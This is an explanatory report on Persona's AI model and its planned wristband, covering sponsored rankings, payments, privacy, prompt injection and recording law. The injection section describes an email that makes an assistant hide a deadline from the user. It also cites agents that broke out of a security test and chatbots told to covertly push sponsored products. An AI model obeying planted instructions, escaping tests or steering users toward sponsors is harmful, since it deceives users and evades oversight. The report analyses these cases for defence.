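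The possible market is also very large. Yadegari expects assistants like Persona to combine shopping, rides, food delivery and email in a single "super app", according to CFi.CN. If that happened, the assistant's owner could influence a great deal of spending, and a small early stake could be worth many times its cost.

Venture investors can make such a bet without thinking it will probably succeed. Even if Vine had put in all $10 million, that would have been about 7% of the fund it closed in 2022. A fund can lose that much on one company and still do well if another grows enormously. The round is therefore evidence that professional investors saw a chance worth funding, but it is little evidence of how well the assistant works.

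The main reason for doubt is that Persona has to succeed with both an assistant and a device. Siddiqui (2026) recalls in *Forget basic transcriptions* that two earlier AI gadgets, the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, left many people wondering whether such products had any future. Siddiqui's counterexample is Plaud, a maker of AI note-taking devices with two million users, which projected $500 million in sales for 2026. But Plaud started with a narrow task that people who attend a lot of meetings already had reason to want done. Persona's band has to be more convenient than its owner's phone, which can run the assistant without the band.

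Competition is also growing quickly. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* reports that Meta, Microsoft and other large companies are developing AI devices for consumers. Eight days after Persona's announcement, Amazon introduced the $74.99 Bee Frontier and the $99.99 Bee Eclipse, which turn conversations into summaries and reminders, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Bee Frontier AI wearable and Bee Eclipse phone accessory* (2026). Their main purpose differs from that of Persona's band, but they may make its $179 price look expensive to people who just want to try an AI wearable. Plaud, whose idea is closer to Persona's, said in June that it would launch a wearable later in the year to feed information directly to AI agents.

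## Sponsored products and purchases

Persona plans to earn money from the wristband and from advertising. In September, RFID世界网 reported that, according to the company's website, the assistant is free and buyers pay for the band once, with no subscription. The advertising would be sponsored results, which are products that sellers pay to have shown. Antipov reported in October that Persona planned to include them in product searches.

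Persona earns money from the band once but pays for a user's errands every month, perhaps $2 for 20 errands with a cheap AI model. If sellers paid a 5% commission, one $40 sponsored purchase would cover that. The 5% is an assumption, since neither the rate nor the method of charging is public. Sellers might pay each time Persona shows a product, a user clicks on it, or someone buys it. Payment per sale would give Persona the strongest reason to have its assistant pick sponsored products.

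### The blind-ranking claim

According to Antipov, the company says the assistant will not know which products sellers have paid to promote. CFi.CN reports a broader promise that recommendations will follow the user's preferences and advertising will not affect the ranking. Both describe a planned feature, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company has tested it.

Advertising could affect what the assistant recommends even if Persona hides every payment from it, because the assistant chooses from a list that other software puts together. Suppose a user asks for a desk lamp. The software searches one or more catalogs and returns eight lamps. The assistant compares them on price, reviews and what it knows of the user's taste, then proposes one. If sellers can pay to be among the eight, their money influences the result before the assistant starts comparing.

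If sellers paid to list three of the eight lamps and the assistant does not detect this, a random pick will be sponsored 37.5% of the time, and a random set of three will include at least one sponsored lamp 82% of the time. A real assistant does not choose at random, and a bad sponsored lamp should usually lose to a good unsponsored one. But the assistant cannot choose even a very good lamp if a sponsored one has displaced it from the list.

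Payment has a smaller effect if some of the sponsored lamps would have made the list anyway. If one of the three would have, random choice would have picked it 12.5% of the time without advertising, and the payments account for the other 25 percentage points. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence the same way, as the chance that a system recommends a product with advertising minus the chance without it. By that definition, Persona's ranking promise holds only if the difference is zero.

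Persona could keep the promise by compiling the list without regard to payment, then collecting a commission if the user buys from a seller that offers one. Many websites earn money from product links this way. But "sponsored results" usually means that sellers pay for placement, and neither report explains how a product would get onto Persona's list.

### What sways a shopping agent

A product's position in the list also affects how often AI agents choose it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store and had AI agents choose one of eight products, using real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste and office lamps. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and tags to separate the effect of each. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was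 chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

The agents still preferred certain positions when they received a plain data list instead of a web page, and a list is probably closer to what Persona's assistant would receive. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the preference. If Persona put its three sponsored lamps at the top, and each top place was twice as likely to be chosen as each of the other five, the sponsored lamps' share of choices would rise from 37.5% to 54.5%. Persona could avoid this by shuffling the list before the assistant gets it.

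Hiding the payments from the assistant may even help advertisers, because a "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of being chosen in the same experiments from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model.

Sellers can also influence an assistant through their own product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may choose differently. The researchers found that a routine update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

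The best argument for Persona's design is that an assistant can't argue for a sponsor if it doesn't know who paid. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much that matters. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. A fifth of the books offered were randomly marked as sponsored, so random choice would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion, and of which books.

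| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

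Persona's plan most resembles the chatbot with neutral descriptions, which had a small effect. The persuading chatbots worked largely by making the other books less appealing, either adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. If the assistant really doesn't know who has paid, it can't selectively do this to unsponsored products.

However, the study does not cover payment for a place on the list, because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random from those that already matched the reader's request. The participants also made the final choice themselves, whereas someone who asks Persona to order a lamp may see only one.

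Users can partly protect themselves from biased recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots whose operators had nudged them toward sponsored products, and found that this request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. It would help less if sellers paid to be on the list of options, because the table would compare only the products on that list.

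### What Persona would have to publish

Outsiders could check the claim if Persona published a few things about how its product search works:

- **Entry.** The rules for adding sponsored products, how many a list can contain, and whether they replace other products.
- **Order.** How the software sorts the list before the assistant reads it.
- **Input.** Samples of exactly what the assistant receives, including the web links.
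- **Results.** How often the assistant recommends the paying sellers' products when the same requests are run with sponsorship switched on and off.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,499 advertisements that outside tools had returned to AI agents. It found that 41.7% of the links in them contained an affiliate code, which identifies who earns a commission on the sale. An assistant that reads such a link could work out that money is involved. To prevent this, Persona would have to remove the codes or keep the assistant from seeing the links.

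The on-and-off comparison would be the most informative because it measures the effect of entry, order and description together. Running 1,000 requests each way would be enough to measure the difference to within about four percentage points. Users can't switch the sponsorship off themselves, so Persona would have to either let an outside auditor run the test or release the raw results.

The assistant could also encounter advertising that Persona did not sell. Pouryousef and colleagues studied the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents use outside tools. They found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of the 101,363 open servers they checked, but just 9.3% of the ads they collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored. It is unclear whether Persona uses such tools for shopping. If it does, even the company may not always know which products are sponsored.

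### Labels in other assistants and US rules

Most large assistants that carry ads keep them apart from the answer. Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' own descriptions as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below the answer, for eligible users of the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
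| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the overview, and inside it in some markets |
| Perplexity | Product listings for shopping, in which advertisers cannot buy a place |
| Claude | No ads or paid product placements |

An independent audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT shows its ads below the response, separate from the generated text. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers. A ChatGPT user can therefore ignore the ad and still have an answer. Persona's plan appears to mix sponsored products with unsponsored ones, so when the assistant proposes a single product, such as a lamp, the recommendation itself may be an ad.

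In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to disclose advertising clearly and conspicuously. Users must be able to tell that a product is sponsored, so it would not be enough for Persona to hide sponsorships from its assistant. In 2002, FTC staff similarly told search engines to disclose payments for inclusion in the results as well as payments for a higher rank. That guidance was for an older technology, but it suggests that Persona should label a sponsored lamp even if the assistant picked it on merit.

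The assistant can't write the label itself if it has no information about who paid. Persona's other software would have to record the payments and add the label after the assistant has chosen a product. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a similar approach for agents in general, in which each paid item carries a tag that the user's app displays regardless of what the model writes. Neither October report mentions whether Persona will label its sponsored results.

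A label would inform users but might not change many decisions. In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants in their research said the AI had affected their decisions.

### From proposal to payment

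Once the assistant has chosen a product, the user has to approve the purchase, and an outside service such as Stripe Link handles the payment. Link is a digital wallet that stores a shopper's card and supplies it at checkout. The company says the assistant never sees the card details. The purchase would probably go like this:

1. The assistant sends the user a message with the product, the seller and the price.
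2. The user approves.
3. Link pays the seller with the stored card.
4. The assistant receives a confirmation, without the card number, and tells the user.

This protects the card well, because someone who stole the assistant's chat records would not find the number there, and no one could trick the assistant into revealing it. It does not stop the assistant from ordering the wrong thing.

The protection also depends on which company's software enforces the approval. If Link waits for the user to confirm, a faulty assistant cannot spend money through it on its own. If Persona's software accepts a "yes" in the chat and then instructs Link to pay, a fault in that software could cause a payment the user didn't approve. Food and rides might not go through Link at all, because Uber and DoorDash normally charge the card saved in the customer's account.

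Approval works best for catching errors visible in the message, such as the wrong color, two lamps instead of one, or a price of $400 instead of $40. People seem willing to turn an assistant down. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most consumers also check a recommendation before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products.

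But users can't catch problems that the message leaves out. It might not mention that a lamp needs an unusual bulb, that the sale is final, or that a free trial renews automatically, which was one of Apple's complaints about Cal AI's payment screen. It also wouldn't normally show a cheaper offer that the assistant overlooked, so a user who sees only the chosen product has no reason to suspect a mistake. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, when several products were identical except for a small difference in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

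Checking everything would solve this, but it would remove much of the convenience. Someone who has approved 30 correct orders in a row will probably read the next message less carefully.

### Who pays for a wrong order

Neither October report describes Persona's refund policy or mentions whether the company will cover its assistant's mistakes. Without such a promise, a user's chance of a refund would depend mainly on whether they approved the order and whether the seller delivered what was ordered.

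If the assistant bought something without approval, the user could dispute the charge as unauthorized, but the card issuer might question that because the user had given the assistant permission to shop. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, and many issuers waive even that. Debit cards give less protection if the customer is slow to report the problem.

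If the user approved the order but the seller sent a different product or nothing, the user could ask the seller for a refund and then dispute the charge with the card issuer, as with any online purchase.

The hardest case is an approved order that the seller filled correctly but the assistant got wrong. Suppose the user asks for running shoes in size 10, but the assistant orders size 9 and the user approves a message that shows only "running shoes, $89". The approval is evidence that the user agreed to the charge. The user could return the shoes if the seller allows it, perhaps paying postage, or ask Persona for compensation. Whether Persona owed anything would depend on its terms of service and state law. For a final-sale item or a nonrefundable flight, the user could lose the full price.

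## Personal data and prompt injection

Persona can't answer an email or plan a dinner without reading some of its user's private information, and it does this in the cloud. According to Antipov, requests and user data go to the company's servers, where the AI model runs. The company makes several promises about that data:

- Persona encrypts it on the way to the servers and in storage.
- Users can delete it.
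- Persona does not sell conversations to advertisers or to data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information.

CFi.CN also reports the encryption and says users can delete their records at any time. Both outlets repeat the company's statements, and neither mentions independent verification.

### What the encryption protects against

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most online services encrypt data in transit, which stops a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi from reading a request, and in storage, which protects against a thief who steals a disk or copies the files without the key.

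Neither kind of encryption keeps the data from Persona itself. Its software has to decrypt an email before the model can summarize it, so anyone who takes control of that software, or logs in with an employee's stolen password, could read the email. A court could also order the company to hand over data. If loose access rules caused the alleged Cal AI leak, encryption in storage would not have prevented it, because a database decrypts its records for anyone who has access under its rules.

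Messages between iMessage users are normally end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that AI tools could undermine this protection, because people don't always know whether someone in a chat has given a company's chatbot access to it. When a user texts Persona, the assistant is the recipient, so the company receives readable text. It may also receive information about people who never signed up, such as a wife who replies to a question about dinner.

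To limit what its servers reveal, Apple handles simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system uses the data only for that request and doesn't let the company read it, Axios reports. But Apple can then keep less of a user's history to personalize later answers. This design would be hard for Persona to copy because it has to keep the details of an errand for hours while it waits for a reply.

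### Deletion, advertising and the privacy policy

Persona's promise not to sell conversations still allows other uses. Persona could use them to decide which sponsored products to show, since a seller can pay for placement without receiving the text. It could also send them to the supplier of its AI model, since it would be paying for a service rather than selling the conversations. There is no evidence that Persona uses conversations for advertising, but an expert quoted by Axios warned that without strong privacy protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist."

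Deletion has limits too. Persona can erase its own copy of an email but can't recall one it has already sent. Copies in backups or held by suppliers may last longer. Deleting old records might not end Persona's access to new mail, so a user who wants to leave should also disconnect it in their Google account.

A privacy policy would normally answer such questions, and the FTC can take action against a US company that breaks its own policy. The October reports don't quote one, so it is unclear what Persona means by "sell" and "delete". The *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) belongs to an unrelated identity-verification company, also called Persona, and covers age and identity checks.

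Even a small service can tell users specifically how it handles their data. The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Finn, another iMessage assistant, explains that OpenAI's Whisper software transcribes users' voice notes and that Finn does not keep the audio afterwards. A similar policy from Persona would name the company whose model reads its users' mail and state how long that company keeps the mail and whether either company trains AI on it.

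### How an email can give the assistant orders

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or file that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to have a password or break any encryption.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains text telling the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so, then sends the user an ordinary-looking summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect an attack.

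This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. Traditional software can keep commands and data separate, but a model has to infer from wording and context which parts are instructions. Training makes it better at this, but it can still make mistakes.

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can put instructions in text the agent reads, directing it to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

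Persona's Gmail integration could supply all three by itself, since an inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reportedly reply. An inbox also receives password-reset links, so a leak could expose accounts the user never connected to Persona.

Some attacks work even when outgoing messages are blocked. Hiding the deadline email, for example, required only text from a stranger and permission to change the inbox.

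### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues measured this in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan AI ran it with several large AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, across 41 scenarios involving office tools, programming and computer screens. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal it.

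About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability only weakly predicted how well it resisted them.

The conditions favored the attackers, who could see the conversation, knew which action to aim for and could try again after watching the agent respond. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen in real life. A stranger emailing a Persona user would know much less than these attackers did. But the agent had only one turn in each attempt, so the competition did not cover attacks that build up over several messages.

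Results for newer models vary widely, even for the same model in different settings.

| Model | Setting | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, one attempt | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Browser | 29.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70% | Anthropic |
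| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser | 0.93% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content handled by an agent | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The Claude figures are for models with extended thinking on and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its own products. With safeguards, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in programming fell to 2.09%. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. A startup that rents the same model does not necessarily get the same safeguards.

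The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, far less often than those hidden in outside content. But the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI attacker that OpenAI had also used to train GPT-5.6 to resist injection, so the model may do worse against attackers it has not trained with.

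The test closest to Persona's situation had a much better result. Willison describes a public challenge to make an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. Its instructions prohibited revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email's contents. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%.

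That result is hard to reconcile with the 17.8% for the same model in the table, but the tests were very different. In the challenge, the model had to protect one secret and had rules written for that purpose, while a personal assistant has to protect a whole inbox and still send useful replies. The attackers may also have differed in skill. Willison took the result as a sign that the labs' training is working, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

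### What the laboratories say

Anthropic and OpenAI both report progress against prompt injection. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best in a general injection test by Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Around the same time, Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5 and found that improved safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

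### Why a 1% success rate is still a risk

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and about 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99^100).

Real prompt injection attempts are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks.

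| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some situations are harder to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, most further attempts are on the hard ones. The simple calculation therefore overstates the danger from a long series of attempts, although 63% is still high. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% within 200, according to VentureBeat.

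An attacker could also send the same email to many people. If Persona had 5,000 users and the attack worked on 1% of them, it would succeed against 50. It could succeed against many more, because all the users presumably have much the same assistant, so an email that works on one may work on others. Anyone who gets into the free beta could first test the attack on their own account without alerting a victim.

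### Defenses and their costs

A filter, which is a second program that scans incoming text, can block anything that looks like an injection. If it caught 90% of attacks, a 1% success rate would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would drop from 63% to about 10%. But a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate email would hide one message a day from someone who receives 100. Persistent attackers can also find gaps. When attackers had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered their success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

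**Limited permissions.** An agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have, so Persona could let the assistant read mail and write drafts but leave the sending to the user, or allow it to write only to people the user has already contacted. *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) reports that large US banks are taking a similar approach with their own agents, limiting how long they run and what sensitive information they can reach. The banks were reacting to a different problem, OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test in July, but tight permissions limit the damage in both cases. They also limit what the assistant can do for the user. For example, an assistant that can't write to strangers can't ask a new restaurant about a table.

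**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** Microsoft uses spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. This takes little effort, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text. A stricter Microsoft system, FIDES, controls where information can flow, and PYMNTS reports that it is designed to block indirect injections by fixed rules. In such a system, ordinary software tracks where each piece of text came from. It could stop an agent that has just read a stranger's email from sending private files to a new address, whatever the email said.

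Strict separation is a problem when an errand depends on text from a stranger. If a restaurant replies that it has no table at seven but could offer eight, the assistant has to act on that email to be useful. The designer has to decide which facts may pass through and which actions they may affect, and an attacker can try to exploit every exception.

Persona already asks users to approve purchases, and it could also ask before sending an email, sharing a file or deleting anything. In February, OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label to ChatGPT that warns users before potentially dangerous actions such as opening external links, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

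Each confirmation interrupts the user and, as with purchases, too many would make people careless. If the assistant writes the confirmation request itself, an injection could make it describe a harmful action as routine, so ordinary software should fill in the actual recipient, attachments and text. Reviewing the agent's activity log afterwards is not a good substitute for confirmation. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complicated for most people to check effectively.

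These defenses work best together. A filter may miss the malicious email, but the assistant still can't forward a tax return if it lacks permission to open the folder.

### Persona's own protections

In their October reports, CFi.CN describes Persona's defenses against phishing and prompt injection as built in, while Antipov writes that the developers are still preparing them. Both could be partly right if the beta has some protections and others are still to come. Neither report explains how the defenses work.

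No outside security test of Persona appears to have been published. Even if the company named the underlying model, test results for that model would only partly show the risk, which also depends on Persona's filters, permissions and confirmation messages. A useful test would have independent attackers email trial accounts on the finished service, with Gmail and the browser connected. It would report how many attempts they made, what they stole or changed, and whether the user saw any sign of it.

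## The wristband planned for December 2026

The Persona Band is a $179 wristband that passes spoken requests to the assistant. As of December 6, 2026, there were no press reports that it had shipped, been delayed or reached a reviewer, so the details below come from the company's announcements.

The band has no screen. RFID世界网 gives its weight as 27 grams and lists two microphones, a three-day battery and support for more than 120 languages. Buyers can choose from four colors and three materials. A ring of light on the front shows what the assistant is doing, such as listening, working on an errand or waiting for the user to confirm something.

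Unlike most of the year's well-known screenless bands, the Persona Band does not track health. *Screenless Wearables Forecast a Minimalist Health-Tracking Future* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Google released the Fitbit Air in May and Garmin released the Cirqa in July, both in response to the fitness band company Whoop. Someone who already wears one of these bands or a smartwatch would have to replace it or wear the Persona Band on the other wrist.

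### From a spoken request to an order

Suppose someone who is cooking runs out of olive oil and wants the assistant to order more. Antipov reports that the wearer starts the band by pressing a button or moving the wrist. The company has not described every later step, but the request would probably go like this:

1. The wearer presses the button or moves the wrist, and the light ring shows that the band is listening.
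2. The microphones record the request. Having two of them lets software compare the sound at each and reduce some of the background noise.
3. The band sends the recording to Persona's servers, probably through the wearer's phone.
4. Software turns the speech into text, and the assistant handles it like a typed message.
5. The assistant finds a bottle of oil and asks for approval. The light ring shows that it is waiting.
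6. The wearer approves, and the assistant places the order.

Approving a purchase is the difficult step on a device without a screen. A light can show that the assistant has a question, but not the brand, size or price. Neither RFID世界网 nor Antipov mentions a speaker that could read these details aloud. The wearer would probably have to check the message on a phone, which makes the band less convenient. If Persona let people approve a purchase by pressing the band, they would be doing so without seeing the details.

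Speech also introduces errors that typing does not. If the software gets each word right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will transcribe a 20-word request perfectly about 67% of the time. Most mistakes would be harmless, but hearing "fifteen" as "fifty" might not be. Accuracy may also vary across the 120 supported languages, and the company has not published figures for it.

### Whether the band needs a phone nearby

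RFID世界网 writes that the band can handle requests while the user is walking, driving or cooking without a phone at hand. The article does not explain how the band connects to the internet, so it is unclear whether a phone must be nearby and switched on.

The wristband will most likely connect to the phone over Bluetooth. Bluetooth uses little power, which suits a light device with a three-day battery, but it usually works only within the same room or a few rooms away. A band with its own mobile connection would need a data plan, and the company says there is no subscription. Persona could pay for the data, but that would add to its monthly costs.

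Other devices do have their own connection. The Luffu Link, a health and safety band from the founders of Fitbit, uses the LTE mobile network, according to *Screenless Luffu Link Is the Next Wearable From the Founders of Fitbit* (Campbell, 2026). Meta's Muse Charm, a pocket device for its Muse assistant, needs a phone only for setup and then works over Wi-Fi or Verizon's 5G network, according to *Meta把AI智能体装进“钥匙扣* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The Charm costs $299, including 12 months of mobile service, and its battery lasts up to 24 hours.

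A band that relies on Bluetooth could still save a request for later. The Pebble Index 01, a ring for voice notes, stores about five minutes of audio when the phone is out of range and sends it once they reconnect, according to GeekRadar's *Pebble’s $99 Index 01 ring records offline* (2026). That delay is fine for a reminder to buy olive oil, but not for someone out running who needs a ride home.

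### Press-to-talk and always-listening devices

Persona chose a press-to-talk design for the wristband. Press-to-talk devices record only after the user presses a button or makes a gesture, whereas always-listening devices record or process nearby speech continuously while they are on.

An always-listening device can help with things its owner didn't think to save. It can recall a restaurant that a friend mentioned last week, or add a promise made in a meeting to a list of tasks. The Friend companion pendant sends its owner messages without being asked, according to Dezeen. A press-to-talk device can't do these things, but it needs less power and collects much less speech.

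Someone who makes 20 ten-second requests a day records a little over three minutes of audio. An always-listening device worn for 16 hours listens for 960 minutes, nearly 300 times as long, and much of the speech it picks up comes from other people.

However, a single button press can start a long recording. Memoket's Gem, an 11-gram wristband, records an entire conversation after one press and can record for about 20 hours on a charge. Volvoikar (2026), in *Memoket's 11g wristband gives your AI apps a memory of your meetings*, notes that a red light shows people nearby when the device is on. The important detail for bystanders is therefore when the Persona Band stops listening. The company has not specified whether it stops when the wearer releases the button, after a pause in speech or after a fixed time. The band's light ring could also warn people, but only if they can see it and know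 what it means.

People can strongly dislike devices that listen constantly. After Friend spent more than $1 million on ads in the New York subway, people wrote "surveillance tool" on the posters, Scientific American reports. Others wrote "get real friends", so some of the anger was about the idea of an AI companion. Persona avoids both complaints by making a device that listens on request and runs errands.

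### Recording-consent law in the US

Whether these devices can legally record a conversation in the US depends on whose conversation it is and where it takes place. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a person to record a private conversation if at least one participant consents, and the person recording can be that participant. Most states have a similar rule, but about a dozen, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require every participant's consent in at least some situations.

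A person who speaks a request into the band is recording only themselves, which needs nobody else's permission. The law becomes relevant if the band picks up other people:

- **A conversation with the wearer.** In a one-party state, the wearer's consent is normally enough. In an all-party state, recording a private conversation without the other person's agreement can be a crime.
- **A conversation between other people.** If the wearer is not taking part, the wearer's consent does not count, even under federal law. An always-listening device left on a table during a private discussion could cause this problem anywhere in the country.
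- **Talk in public.** These laws mostly protect conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. A loud remark in a crowded café usually gets less protection than a talk in someone's kitchen.

The laws are also mainly aimed at intentional recording. A wearer is unlikely to get into legal trouble if the band picks up a few words from a bystander during a request. Someone who deliberately starts the band to record a colleague's private remarks is more likely to, whatever the company intended the device for.

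California lets a person who was illegally recorded sue for $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. Converting the speech to text and deleting the audio may not remove the risk, because the federal definition of interception covers acquiring the contents of a conversation, even if no recording is kept. A person who wears an always-listening device in an all-party consent state should ask permission before each private conversation. That is awkward to do all day, which gives press-to-talk a considerable practical advantage.

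### Accidental activation

The wrist movement is probably included because pressing a button on a wristband takes the other hand, whereas a button on a ring can be pressed with the thumb of the same hand. The person cooking or driving in RFID世界网's examples may not have a second hand free.

But people move their wrists all day, so the band could start listening by accident. If a wearer turns the wrist 2,000 times a day and the band mistakes one turn in 1,000 for the signal, this will happen twice a day. Both numbers are assumptions, and Persona has not published a rate of false activations. The band could require a more distinctive movement, such as two quick turns, but it would then miss more intentional signals.

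An accidental recording sends a few seconds of private speech to the cloud and could also start a task. If the band activates as someone jokes, "Let's just cancel the whole trip," the assistant might treat the remark as an instruction. Purchases need confirmation, but a cancellation or an email might not.

Persona could reduce the risk by having the band stop if it detects no speech within a second or two, and by letting users turn the gesture off. A short vibration would alert a wearer who isn't looking at the light. The Pebble ring has no motion sensor, as LordOfTheSmartRings' *Pebble Index 01 Review* (2026) notes, so a gesture can't trigger it, though its owner could still press the button by mistake.

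### Rival devices and their reviews

The Persona Band would enter a crowded market at a mid-range price. Amazon, Meta and several startups sell or plan to sell small devices for talking to AI, though the devices' functions overlap only partly.

| Device | Price | When it listens | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Band | $179 | After a button press or wrist movement | Errands |
| Amazon Bee Frontier | $74.99 | During conversations | Summaries and reminders |
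| Pebble Index 01 | $99 | While the user holds a button | Notes and reminders |
| Friend pendant | $129 for the 2025 model | All the time | Companionship |
| Button | About $180 | After a button press | Questions and requests to a chatbot |
| Memoket Gem | $199 | After a button press, for a whole conversation | Records of meetings |
| Sandbar Stream | $249 or $299 | After a press on a touchpad | Voice notes and AI conversation |
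| Meta Muse Charm | $299 | After a press on a fingerprint button | Errands, research and meeting notes |

The cost of owning each device depends on subscriptions and lifespan as well as price. Persona and Pebble charge no subscription. Sandbar includes three months of its paid service with the Stream ring, but the ring and app also work without it, according to Tom's Guide's *New smart ring aims to put an AI assistant on your finger*. The Muse Charm may become more expensive after its first year of mobile service. Owners can't recharge or replace the Pebble ring's battery, which should last about two years, so a regular user would pay roughly $50 a year for new rings. The Persona Band would have to last more than three and a half years to cost less per year.

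The Muse Charm is the Persona Band's closest rival in function. Muse connects to email, calendars and payments, asks for approval before it spends money or posts anything, and keeps a record of its actions the user can inspect. 财联社 reports that the Charm has a two-inch touchscreen and a speaker, so a user can check an order on it before approving. It also has two cameras. The Band is $120 cheaper and would be worn on the wrist, while the Charm goes in a pocket or on a key ring. The Charm is already on sale in limited numbers to adults in the US.

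Amazon's Bee Frontier is a silicone wristband that also clips to clothing, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*. The Stream ring is partly for talking with an AI. Pressing it pauses the user's music and captures a thought, and the user can interrupt the AI's spoken answer mid-sentence, according to Fast Company (2025).

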